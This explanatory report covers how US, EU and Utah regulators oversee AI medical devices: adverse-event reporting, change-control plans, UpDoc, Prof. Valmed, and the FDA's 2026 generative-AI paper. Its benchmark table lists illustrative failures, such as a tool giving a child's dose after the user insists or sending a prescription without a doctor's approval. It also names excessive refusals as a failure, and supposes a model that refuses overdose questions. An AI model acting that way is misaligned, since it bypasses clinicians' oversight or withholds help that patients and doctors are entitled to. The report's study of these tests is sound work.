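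Ren and colleagues also searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers had published through regulators in 18 European countries. They found no matching report or notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They may have missed some matches because a report gave a different product name. Even so, a hospital checking these public records would have found little warning of about half of the recalls.

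### What the adverse-event reports show

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 823 AI devices cleared from 2010 to 2023 with adverse event reports in MAUDE and found only 943 reports over those years. A laboratory system that identifies microbes accounted for 319, and a blood glucose monitor with a phone app for 275. They state that fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure looks too high, because by their own counts the four largest product categories had 776 reports, or 82%. By either figure, almost all AI devices had few reports or none.

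A large number of reports does not show that a product is bad. Babic and colleagues suggest that the makers of the two products may have been more diligent about reporting. Many of the glucose reports described mistakes by users, such as one who had used expired test strips. The database contained two reports classed as deaths, both about the glucose monitor, and neither identified the device as the cause. None of the reports in the database gave the location of the event, and 73% did not indicate whether a health professional had made the report.

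More complete reports would still miss some of the most important errors in AI software, because each report describes one event. Babic and colleagues imagine a program that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The program greatly overestimates the group's risk, but no single prediction is enough to show this, because a patient with an 80% chance of having a disease may still not have it. Similarly, nobody can tell from one missed cancer that a program misses more cancers in women than in men.

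The form also has no place to report a gradual loss of accuracy. In covariate shift, a program is used on patients who differ from those in its training data, as when a maker trains it on obese younger men and a clinic uses it for older men who are not obese. In concept drift, the relationship between the patients' characteristics and the disease changes. A program can also be unstable, giving very different results for two patients who are alike in every medically important way. Someone can discover this only by comparing at least two patients.

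Babic and colleagues propose that makers report to the FDA every quarter on changes in training data, conditions of use and performance. They also suggest labels that describe the patients on whom the maker trained and tested the program. A hospital could use those labels to see whether its own patients are different, but not to tell when performance had begun to fall.

### Why a plausible wrong answer goes unreported

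Suppose a doctor asks an AI tool that bases its answers on retrieved documents which painkiller to give a patient with mild kidney disease. The tool recommends ibuprofen and cites a real study, but leaves out the warning that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys. The doctor prescribes it, and a month later the patient's kidneys are worse. The doctor may not remember using the tool, and has little reason to suspect it because kidney disease often gets worse on its own.

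A doctor who suspects the tool gave a wrong answer may work in an office that has no duty to report it. If the doctor complains to the maker, the maker must consider whether the wrong answer was a malfunction, which US rules define as a failure to meet the device's specifications or otherwise perform as intended. A maker that warns users to check every answer could argue that its tool worked as intended even though the answer was wrong.

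If the doctor spots the omission and prescribes something else, nobody is harmed. Even a hospital would not have to report the error, and the doctor probably won't report it. Babic and colleagues describe a similar problem in which emergency doctors ignore software they find useless, and neither the maker nor the FDA learns why. A wrong answer is likely to be reported only if someone discovers the error after it has done serious harm.

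The reporting duties also apply only to devices. If a company's answer tool falls outside the device rules, those rules do not require the company to report even a death to the FDA.

### The FDA's questions about real-world performance

In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA acknowledged that makers test many AI devices mainly on stored cases or fixed benchmarks, and that such tests are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked for methods already in use in clinics, with comments due by 1 December 2025.

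The agency asked which measures of safety and reliability people use, over what period, and where the data come from, such as medical records, device logs or patients' own accounts. It asked how they divide the work between experts and automated monitoring. It also asked what signs should trigger a closer look, what to do when performance falls, how doctors' habits affect results, and what hinders monitoring, including the protection of patients' privacy.

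Such monitoring could find errors in groups of patients that individual reports miss, but only if someone knows the right answers. A hospital can check a stroke program against the final diagnosis. There is no such record for a tool that answers doctors' questions, so an expert would have to review a sample of its answers. The document changed no rules, but the FDA has since considered accepting less evidence before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, which makes these questions more pressing.

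### Utah's staged permission for AI prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. Adults pay $4.99 a month for an app from Nolla Health, answer questions about their health and scan their faces from five angles. The app can prescribe only treatments that go on the skin. It refers severe or complex cases to a doctor, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026).

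ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the company's three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
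| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of each month's prescriptions, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor |

To reach the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. It also sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The company's chief medical adviser told KSL that it had tested more than 10,000 cases before the pilot.

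Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state temporarily relaxes some of its own rules for Nolla but does not certify, endorse or approve the company's use of AI. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the app's output. Federal law still applies, and Nolla must obtain any other permits it needs.

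Utah had used a similar design in January 2026 for Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Physicians had to check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then about 10% of the rest, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the state's medical licensing board urged officials to suspend the pilot in April. The board objected that the state had not consulted it, and argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision about doses, side effects and other drugs (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that its job was to judge whether a company could use AI safely enough to deserve temporary relief. Reported incidents had posed at most a "minor-to-moderate risk" to patients, according to Hooper Lundy. The state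 involved board members in the Nolla pilot from the start.

The staged design avoids one weakness of accident reports, because a physician reviews every decision in the first two stages and can catch an error even if the patient never complains. The state can also calculate an error rate, because it knows how many patients the app has treated. A cleared device, by contrast, can go to any number of hospitals at once. Lee and colleagues suggest a related change, under which clearance would lapse unless the maker supplied confirming data.

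The tests for moving up are less demanding than they sound. With one prescription per patient, 95% agreement would allow five disagreements in the first 100, and a disagreement might be as minor as the strength of a cream or as serious as a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. Physicians who see the app's choice first may also approve it too readily. The absence of serious adverse events in a few hundred patients is weak evidence that rare harms won't occur. Acne is a relatively easy condition to start with because its treatments are few and well understood. Agreement would be much harder to measure for a tool that writes free-text answers, because two good answers can differ in many ways.

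Physicians also review the smallest share of prescriptions when the app has the most patients. If the app issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month of the third stage, physicians would check about 100, plus any cases with side effects or referrals. A state that adopted this design more widely would need a rule for returning to full review if the results got worse or the company changed the software.

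## How may a cleared tool change?

Makers revise medical software constantly, and the FDA never sees many of the revisions. The maker of a device on the 510(k) route needs a new clearance only for a major change in intended use or for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". The effect can be good or bad, so a change meant to improve patients' outcomes significantly probably needs a new submission too, according to the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017). The maker cannot sell a version that needs a new clearance until the agency grants it.

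The maker decides whether a change meets that test. The FDA recommends that it look for new and altered risks, including unintended ones, such as an operating system upgrade disrupting other code in the device. The agency treats every software change as a design change, whether the maker calls it a patch, a bug fix or a tweak, so the maker must review, approve and record every change, even those it doesn't submit to the FDA. FDA investigators can ask for the records. Updates that only affect security generally need no submission, according to a summary by DiMe, a digital medicine society. RAPS reported that a 2016 draft of the guidance made a similar exception for changes that only return a device to the specifications the FDA last cleared. Rules for high-risk devices are stricter. Changes to a device with premarket approval generally require a supplementary application, according to the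 Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

The EU has no single test for changes to a cleared tool. For a class III device, the notified body must approve any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. Makers of class IIa and most class IIb devices must tell their notified body about substantial changes to their quality management system or the range of devices it covers, and their contracts with that body must also cover changes to a device's design or intended use. The phrase "significant change" comes from a transitional rule that lets devices certified under the EU's older directives stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, but only if the maker does not significantly change their design or intended purpose. Under this rule, European regulators count a modified algorithm or a new diagnostic feature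 as significant, but not a bug fix. The AI Act has a separate category, "substantial modification", which excludes changes that the maker planned and documented at the first conformity assessment.

### Predetermined change control plans

A maker that wants to retrain its software every few months could need a new 510(k) each time. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA decides on the changes in advance. Covington dates the first such plan to 2020, and Congress added them to the device law in December 2022. Section 360e–4 of the U.S. Code lets the FDA clear a plan if the device is safe and effective without the changes and would remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The agency can also set performance requirements for the changes.

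If a company uses a device with one of these plans as a predicate, Congress requires it to compare its own product with the version the FDA originally cleared, not one later changed under the plan. Otherwise, the FDA could clear new devices by comparing them with versions that no reviewer had examined.

The FDA published final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It recommends that a plan have three parts:

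- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It states whether the software will update itself and whether all users will get the same update.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It fixes the pass marks in advance.
- The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of each change with those of the unchanged device, and considers what happens if the maker makes all the changes.

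*Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar on the 2024 version, gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allowed the maker to retrain the software to work faster, as long as its accuracy stayed above a set level. The maker could therefore release a version that was 20% faster and equally accurate without a new submission. It could not do the same with a version for a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan did not list that change. A listed change that misses its pass mark also falls outside the plan. The maker then has to apply the ordinary rule, and in most cases it will need a new submission.

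The FDA prefers plans that list a few specific changes the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data from the same kind of patients, or accepting the same signal from another source. The device must keep its intended use, and the plan can rarely alter the conditions or patients named in the clearance. FDA staff said that makers of generative AI devices can also use these plans, but that the guidance has no specific advice for them. In a summary for a November 2024 meeting of its digital health advisory committee, the FDA said it had not yet authorised any "unlocked" AI device, meaning one whose model can keep changing in use.

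Buyers should be able to see what a plan allows. The FDA names the plan and its version number in the clearance letter, and it recommends that makers describe each update and the device's current performance in the labelling.

A study of the years 2023 to 2025 by Patryk Dabek and colleagues found that most makers of AI devices do not use these plans. The researchers called this a "missed opportunity", according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Plans are optional, and the procedure may discourage some makers. Adding a plan to a device already on sale generally requires a new 510(k), and if the maker and the FDA cannot agree on a plan, the agency may clear the device without it.

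### Four changes to a retrieval-grounded tool

The FDA designed much of its guidance for models that makers retrain, but a retrieval-grounded tool can change a great deal without retraining. A company whose answer tool falls outside the device rules can make all of the following changes without telling the FDA.

Adding or withdrawing documents doesn't change the software, so a maker might argue that it has not modified the device. That argument is stronger if the FDA cleared the tool to search a regularly updated library. But a new document can affect answers on other subjects, because the tool gives the model only a limited number of passages, and a new passage may displace one that mattered. If the new documents could significantly affect safety, the maker should apply the ordinary rule.

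The closest precedent concerns laboratory tests that show which antibiotics work against a bacterium. These tests rely on breakpoints, the drug concentrations that separate susceptible bacteria from resistant ones. The FDA posts the breakpoints it recognises on a website, and notes in *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) that makers may use a plan to update their devices when that list changes. A weekly update of medical guidelines is similar, since an outside authority decides what is correct, but it is harder to test because each guideline is many pages of text that could affect many answers, rather than a single number.

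A new search method might split documents into shorter chunks, use a different embedding model or rank results in another way. This is a design change, and it can alter the passages used for every answer. Search results may improve on average but become dangerously worse in some cases, for example if shorter chunks separate a dose from its warning. The maker would have to test for such effects before deciding that it did not need a new clearance.

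Most tools also send the model standing instructions with every question, such as to answer only from the passages supplied. An engineer can rewrite these in a minute. The FDA's 2017 guidance defines software as "electronic instructions used to control the actions or output" of a device. This definition fits these instructions, so the maker has to assess and record the rewrite like any other change. New instructions can also change the intended use. If the maker tells the model to choose one treatment instead of summarising the options, or to address patients instead of doctors, the tool is doing something the FDA did not review.

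A new foundation model changes the part of the tool that writes every answer. The maker could hardly rule out a significant effect without retesting the whole tool, and even a large improvement would probably require a new 510(k). A change control plan might avoid that, but the maker would have to describe a model that may not exist yet and assess its risks without knowing how the supplier trained it. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) makes the more general point that makers can seldom fully specify changes to generative AI in advance. A maker could instead ask the FDA to accept any successor model that passes a fixed test, but the agency's guidance does not settle whether it would agree to rely entirely on that test.

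European regulators would probably treat a new model or search method as a modified algorithm. It is less clear how they would treat a new document.

The FDA may change these rules. In its August 2026 discussion paper, it considered options ranging from having the maker record the change in its own quality system to requiring FDA authorisation beforehand, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

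### A plan for weekly updates

Suppose the FDA has cleared a tool that answers hospital doctors' questions about treating adults with heart disease. Its corpus holds 150 guidelines from four medical societies, and the maker wants to update it every Sunday night. When the FDA reviewed the tool, it had answered 388 of 400 test questions correctly. A hypothetical plan might contain these rules:

| Part of the plan | Rule |
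|---|---|
| Permitted changes | The maker may add guidelines for adults from the four societies and remove those that the societies replace or withdraw, up to ten documents a week. The search method, instructions and model stay the same. |
| Test set | The tool answers the same 400 questions, which its developers never see. They include 60 about doses and dangerous drug combinations, and 40 that the tool should decline to answer. Two cardiologists write ten more questions for each changed guideline and correct any old answers that it makes wrong. |
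| Pass mark | The tool must get at least 380 of the 400 right, including all 60 safety questions, and at least nine of the ten on each changed guideline. It answers every question three times, and the question counts as right only if all three answers are correct and their sources support them. |
| Rollback | If the update fails, the tool keeps the previous week's corpus and declines questions about the guidelines that changed. If a serious error appears after release, the maker does the same within a day. |

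If the maker restores the old corpus after an update fails, the tool also has to decline questions on the affected subjects until an update passes, because the old corpus may contain advice that a society withdrew for safety reasons.

The pass mark stays at 380 all year, so small weekly drops cannot add up as they can in a chain of predicates.

Even a perfect score on the 60 safety questions is limited evidence. If they were a random sample of the safety questions that doctors ask, the tool's true error rate could still be almost 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Repeating the same questions every week would not lower that limit much. To lower it to 1%, the tool would have to answer about 300 safety questions without an error.

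Grading would also be a burden, because the main test alone produces 1,200 answers a week. The maker would probably use another language model to grade them and have doctors check a sample. The maker would then have to convince the FDA that this model was reliable.

Some changes would not fit the plan. The maker could not add a guideline on children, because the FDA cleared the tool only for adults. If a society began to publish its advice as flowcharts and the search software could read only text, the maker would need a new search method. If two societies gave contradictory advice, the cardiologists might have no agreed answer to test against. In these cases the maker would have to leave the material out or go back to the ordinary rule. The plan could cover some emergencies. If a regulator bans a heart drug on a Tuesday, the tool should not go on recommending it until Sunday, so the plan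 could let the maker block answers about the drug immediately and run the full test afterwards.

### Changes the maker does not choose

The weekly plan works only if the model stays the same, which the maker may not control if another company runs the model. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists a supplier's updates among the reasons a device may behave differently after FDA review.

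The ordinary rule assumes that the maker assesses a change before releasing it. But when a supplier makes the change, doctors may be using the new version before the maker finds out. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that quality rules also require makers to verify a device again after they change its design, but generative AI may drift without any distinct change that would prompt a check.

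The FDA asked in Question 24 of its August 2026 paper how makers should detect and respond to changes in other companies' foundation models. Covington reports that the agency mentioned contracts and technical controls as possible methods.

One technical control is version pinning, in which the maker's software always requests a particular version of the model and the supplier agrees not to alter that version. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, advises makers to negotiate pinning and notice of changes now. Pinning lasts only until the supplier retires the version. The maker has to switch by that date and may need a new clearance before then. A maker that runs a downloaded model on its own computers avoids this problem but cannot use models that suppliers offer only online.

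A notice clause requires the supplier to warn the maker before a change. Hall Render suggests that companies also look at audit rights and contingency plans in these contracts. The notice must give the maker time to test the new model and, if necessary, get it cleared, and a small company may struggle to get such terms from a large AI developer. The supplier also has to realise that a change matters. It might not mention a new safety filter that makes the model refuse questions about overdoses, although an emergency doctor would notice the refusals at once. The FDA has suggested that developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models, including commitments to announce updates. Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, told MedTech Dive that the agency may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates".

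Repeated testing does not require the supplier's cooperation. In October 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether a nightly performance test would be enough to detect an unannounced change by a cloud supplier. The 2026 discussion paper describes repeating tests on a schedule and after events such as a change of model, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A nightly test could still leave doctors using an altered tool for most of a day. It could also miss small changes. On a 400-question test, a fall in accuracy from 97% to 96% means four more wrong answers, which may be due to chance if the model's answers vary from one run to the next. A new error about a rare drug would not show up unless a question covered that drug.

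The maker also has to decide in advance what to do if the tool fails a nightly test. The maker can restore an old corpus from its own files, but it cannot restore a model that the supplier has replaced. It may then have to switch the tool off, unless it has already tested a second model that it is allowed to use.

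## How have regulators treated medical tools built on language models?

MedTech Dive reported that by November 2024 the FDA had authorised nearly 1,000 devices with AI, none of which used generative AI. Since then, at least two products with language models have gone on sale as medical devices. In the United States, UpDoc's model talks with patients but does not set their insulin doses. In the EU, the model in Prof. Valmed writes answers that doctors may rely on when choosing a diagnosis or treatment.

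### UpDoc

UpDoc is a prescription app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A doctor or other provider enters a treatment plan in a web portal that specifies the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar range and the rule for changing the dose. The patient then reports blood sugar readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, by keypad or by chatting or speaking with the "UpDoc Agent". The app then gives instructions for the next dose.

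The maker told the FDA that these instructions depend solely on the provider's plan. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* infers from the public documents that the model probably turns the conversation into structured data and conventional software applies the plan to it. No adjustment can exceed 20% of the dose unless the provider chooses another limit. If the patient reports a symptom the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

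These safeguards matter because the software can calculate correctly from a wrong number. Suppose a patient with a target range of 80 to 130 says "seventy", and the agent records 170. The calculator would then treat a low reading as a high one, and might raise a dose it should lower. The 20% limit would reduce the harm. So would a plan that averages several readings, since one mistake would count for less.

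UpDoc's maker applied on 29 September 2025 and received clearance 85 days later. The database entry, FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2025), classes UpDoc as a drug dose calculator. Its predicate was d-Nav, an insulin calculator that uses readings patients type in or load from a glucose meter. The maker listed voice and chat among the key differences, but the FDA found the two devices substantially equivalent. UpDoc therefore did not need the De Novo route for new types of device.

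In its decision summary, the FDA entered "Not applicable" under non-clinical performance and clinical studies. The maker confirmed in its own summary that it had done no clinical testing. The FDA relied instead on usability studies and software documentation. Patients and providers carried out the critical tasks in the usability studies, and the agency concluded that they could do so without errors that would endanger patients. The summary does not give the number of participants or their results. The software documentation covered design, tests, risk analysis and cybersecurity, and the FDA held it to the standard for software of "major" concern because a wrong insulin dose can do serious harm.

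Skipping a clinical study of the dose calculation was reasonable because the provider chooses the rule and engineers can check whether the software follows it. The conversation is harder to check because patients can phrase the same report in countless ways. The decision summary doesn't mention a language model, and it gives no figure for how often the agent records a wrong number or misses a symptom. The maker may have included tests for these errors in its software documentation, but a doctor deciding whether to prescribe the app can't see them.

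The predetermined change control plan also focuses on dosing. The maker may add newly approved insulins, adjust default values, accept data from new sources and offer the app in languages such as Spanish and Mandarin. The dosing logic must stay deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose, and the software must pass every automated test. The plan does not list a new language model among the permitted changes, so the maker would have to assess one under the ordinary rule for software changes. The plan treats an added language as a change to the user interface, although a model that records numbers reliably in English could do worse in Mandarin.

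Digital Health Insights reported that lawyers at the Nixon Law Group called the clearance a possible "regulatory blueprint for clinical AI" because a separate dosing engine seems easier to validate. Other makers can follow the blueprint only if conventional software can make the medical decision. A tool that answers doctors' open-ended questions has no such engine, because its product is the text the model generates.

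### Does UpDoc count as regulated generative AI?

The company did not announce UpDoc until 25 June 2026. HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) reports that the company described the product as the first FDA-cleared platform of its kind with language models that talk to patients. Yet in September MedTech Dive wrote that no device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way". In August it had reported only that most authorised AI devices do not use generative AI.

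Both accounts can be right if "in a regulated way" means that generated text or a generated decision is the medical function, because UpDoc's model collects information and conventional software sets the dose. But if the phrase covers any generative model inside a cleared device, UpDoc is a counterexample. The FDA-cleared indications for use include data that patients report through "voice or text-based interactions", so the conversation is part of the regulated product. The decision summary does not name the technology behind the conversation, so a reader of the FDA's file could easily miss that it uses a generative model.

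In 2024 the glucose monitor company Dexcom added a generative feature to its regulated over-the-counter sensors that gives users personalised wellness recommendations. Dexcom told MedTech Dive that the feature did not require a submission to the FDA, and the FDA did not review it before release.

### Prof. Valmed

Prof. Valmed gives health professionals recommendations on diagnosis and treatment. It bases its answers on retrieved documents, according to a post by AI Quality & Testing Hub, a company that helped develop it. VDE (2025), a German technology association whose health experts also worked on the project, announced in April 2025 that a notified body had certified the tool in class IIb, the second-highest risk class. VDE called it the first AI tool for clinical decision support to receive such a certificate.

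The notified body had to audit the company's quality management and examine technical files, including the clinical evaluation. It may check only a sample of a company's files in this class, but a company with one product of this type has only one file.

It is much easier to see how a kidney risk calculator would pass a clinical evaluation than how an answer tool would. For the answer tool, the company and the notified body had to decide which questions could represent all those doctors might ask, how many wrong answers were tolerable, and who would judge the answers. EU law does not require them to publish those decisions for a class IIb device of this kind.

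The partners' public statements are mostly about how they built the tool. heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device* describes an "AI quality stack" meant to ensure safety, transparency and reliability. These are aims, announced by organisations that had helped develop the product. A hospital that wants to know the tool's error rate or which documents it searches has to ask the company.

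| What a buyer might ask | UpDoc | Prof. Valmed |
|---|---|---|
| What is the approved use? | The FDA published the full wording | The partners describe it as support for diagnosis and treatment |
| What did the reviewers examine? | The FDA published a summary without detailed results | The law sets out what they must examine, but their assessment is confidential |
| How often does the model make mistakes? | The FDA's summary gives no figure | The maker has no duty to publish one |
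| Which changes may the maker make? | The FDA's summary lists them | The maker and the notified body agree on them in private |

The certificate still has value because it means that someone outside the company examined the evidence. Nobody at the FDA has done this for the answer tools that hundreds of thousands of American doctors use. *Prof. Valmed after the CE mark*, by iatroX, a vendor in the same market, points out that the mark changes where a company may sell its product and what it may claim, but leaves practical questions about clinical use unanswered.

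### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

Neither decision gives other developers a public method for proving that a tool with open-ended answers is safe. The FDA took up that problem in a discussion paper on 18 August 2026, in which it asked 26 questions. The agency describes the paper as an early request for views, and the paper does not cover whether the FDA could adopt these ideas without a new law. According to Covington, many companies had expected draft guidance instead. The firm adds that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in general in 2019 and its main guidance only years later.

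The paper starts with a grid for judging risk. One axis is how independently the software acts. Crowell & Moring lists its four levels: information that leaves the decision open, information that directs an action, action under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. The other axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

The FDA's examples show why it wants both axes. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks as low risk, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain ranks as high risk, though both only provide information. Software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat poses less risk than software that orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if both are equally autonomous. Advice on adjusting long-acting insulin also ranks as high risk, according to Innolitics, so an app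 like UpDoc would face demanding requirements whether or not it contained a language model.

The FDA would look at what the software does in practice, regardless of its label. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating of a tool that tells patients what to do. The agency would also examine realistic conversations from start to finish, because a chat might begin with general facts about a painkiller and end with an instruction to take two tablets. It is considering higher ratings for tools aimed at patients, who may be less able than doctors to recognise a mistake.

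Software that decides who needs urgent care may delay treatment if it fails to send a patient to hospital. If it sends too many people, it causes unnecessary care and anxiety, and Hall Render notes that users may also stop trusting it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the grid's two axes but objects that the line between informing and directing is unclear. It argues that two makers could rate similar products differently, and FDA reviewers would have no common standard for resolving the difference. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and foundation model companies, also fears that a small difference in rating could bring far heavier duties, leading makers to design their products around the boundaries. It opposes treating every tool for patients as riskier, arguing that a list of topics to raise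 at the next appointment is safer than an instruction to change a dose.

Covington also points out that the FDA does not explain how much evidence it would expect in each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to the existing device classes. A maker could therefore place its product on the grid correctly and still not know what to submit.

### Testing software the way doctors are tested

The FDA proposes to judge these tools by their competency. Its approach is "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed", according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Medical boards test a sample of a doctor's knowledge rather than every case that might come up, and the doctor then practises under supervision before working alone. The FDA would similarly start with benchmarks, move on to checks in more realistic clinical conditions,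 and continue to have the tool reassessed after its release.

Comparing a model to a doctor who has passed an exam gives the FDA a practical way to judge it, since nobody can test every question a user might type. But an exam predicts a doctor's work partly because people who have one ability tend to have related ones. A doctor who can treat a skin rash also knows that a question about poison ivy concerns a plant, whereas the system tested by Kim and colleagues retrieved passages about the comic-book character. A high score on hard questions is therefore weaker evidence that a model can answer easy ones than it would be for a doctor. An error about a drug in a popular tool can also reach every hospital that uses it, while a doctor who misunderstands the drug endangers only his or her own patients.

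The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. It would prefer that makers show how well a tool performs particular tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care. The Chamber and the FDA may disagree less than it sounds, because the FDA also wants to tie its tests to a tool's intended use. Lenz considers benchmarking and clinical confirmation new names for verification and validation, the checks device makers already do.

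The FDA lists ten elements that a benchmark might cover, and a maker would test only those relevant to its product. The elements below follow Innolitics' summary of the paper, and the failures are illustrative.

| Element | A failure the test should catch |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | The tool reassures a patient whose chest pain is getting worse |
| Staying within its scope | A tool for adults gives a dose for a child after the user insists |
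| Admitting uncertainty | The tool gives a confident answer from an outdated guideline |
| Clinical knowledge | The tool overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs |
| Gathering information | The tool settles on a diagnosis before asking about recent travel |
| Calculation | The tool confuses pounds with kilograms when working out a dose |
| Communication | The patient misunderstands instructions full of medical terms |
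| Consistency | The tool changes its recommendation when the user rewords the question |
| Performance across groups | The tool mishears patients with a regional accent more often |
| Acting through other software | The tool sends a prescription without waiting for a doctor's approval |

The FDA would count both excessive refusals and answers on subjects the tool shouldn't address as failures to stay within scope, so a maker couldn't pass by having its tool refuse to answer.

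The maker would have to test the finished product, including its instructions, search software and documents, because the same foundation model can behave differently in two products. A model's high score on a medical licensing exam would not be enough. For UpDoc, the relevant tests would include how well it recognises emergencies and understands different accents, but the FDA's summary reports no results for either.

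The FDA acknowledges that public benchmarks have weaknesses. The model may have seen the questions in training, the best models may all score near the maximum, or the questions may not resemble what real patients ask. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency is considering whether independent organisations could maintain the test sets and do part of the assessment. If the questions stayed secret, such an organisation could test every maker's model on the same questions, and reviewers could compare the scores. Innolitics welcomes that prospect.

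Lenz finds that the FDA leaves a more basic gap by not explaining how to write design requirements for software whose answers vary. Makers set their pass marks from those requirements. A calculator can simply be required to give the correct number, but for a tool that explains treatment options, someone first has to decide which facts a good answer must include and whether an answer that omits one of them fails.

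### Clinical confirmation

A benchmark cannot show how a tool will perform in a busy clinic. The FDA therefore describes five ways to confirm the results, in rising order of rigour and exposure of patients:

- In a retrospective evaluation, the maker runs the tool on inputs from real patients, with some artificial cases where real ones are scarce.
- In a shadow deployment, the tool runs during live care and the maker records its answers, but they do not affect anyone's treatment.
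- In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients and talk to the tool.
- In clinician adjudication, clinicians judge the tool's output on real cases, sometimes without knowing whether it came from software.
- In a prospective study, the maker follows patients from the start, and may assign them at random to care with or without the tool.

The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device. For a tool that answers doctors' questions, the cheaper methods could reveal many wrong answers. But a shadow deployment would not show whether doctors notice the errors, because the doctors never use the answers. Measuring over-reliance requires doctors to make decisions while using the tool.

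Many open questions have no single correct answer, so the FDA suggests comparing the tool either with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". The median clinician is the easier standard, and half of all clinicians do at least as well. The comparison would also have to count dangerous errors separately, because if a doctor and a tool each get five questions in 100 wrong, the doctor's mistakes might all be minor while one of the tool's could kill someone. The agency also asked how large these studies should be, since they may not measure the outcomes that trials usually use to calculate sample sizes.

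### Who may grade the answers

The FDA wants graders to be independent of both the device's maker and the company that built the foundation model, and it would apply the same condition to a language model used as a grader. If a tool's answers come from one developer's model, a model from the same developer could not grade them. This is sensible, since two models with similar training may make the same mistakes.

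Automatic grading would make large tests affordable. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) describes a trade-off between rigour, practicality and scale, with benchmarks, human reviewers and model-based graders as the main options. Innolitics suggests having people grade 1,000 reports from a set of 10,000, then using their grades to prepare a model to grade the rest. In 2024 it proposed that engineers and radiologists audit such a grader and require an acceptance rate above 95%, and that a second model also check the grader.

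A high rate of agreement can be misleading when errors are rare. If a tool answers 10,000 questions and gets 200 wrong, a grader that marks every answer correct will agree with human experts 98% of the time without catching any errors. The audit therefore has to include enough answers that experts know are wrong, and measure how many of them the grader catches.

### Confidential files on foundation models

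A device maker that uses another company's model may be unable to tell the FDA how that model was trained. The agency proposes that foundation model developers could voluntarily put this information in a master file, an existing type of confidential submission that other companies can cite with the owner's permission. According to Innolitics, the file could describe the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, known failures in healthcare, results for different groups of people, and commitments to announce updates.

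Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains that a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to prove that its own product works. Several makers could refer to the same file, so the developer would not have to answer the same questions for each of them.

Developers may not submit these files because, as the FDA acknowledges, they have "limited incentive to disclose". The agency asks what would make the files worthwhile. Innolitics thinks a developer could use one to attract customers who need clearance for their own products. Even a complete file would not help a hospital directly, because the FDA would keep it confidential.

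### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after it

The paper's most contested idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a tool's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitored it more closely afterwards. The maker could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule, have clinicians review a sample of real answers, and watch for a gradual decline in performance. The FDA also asks whether other software could do some of this monitoring.

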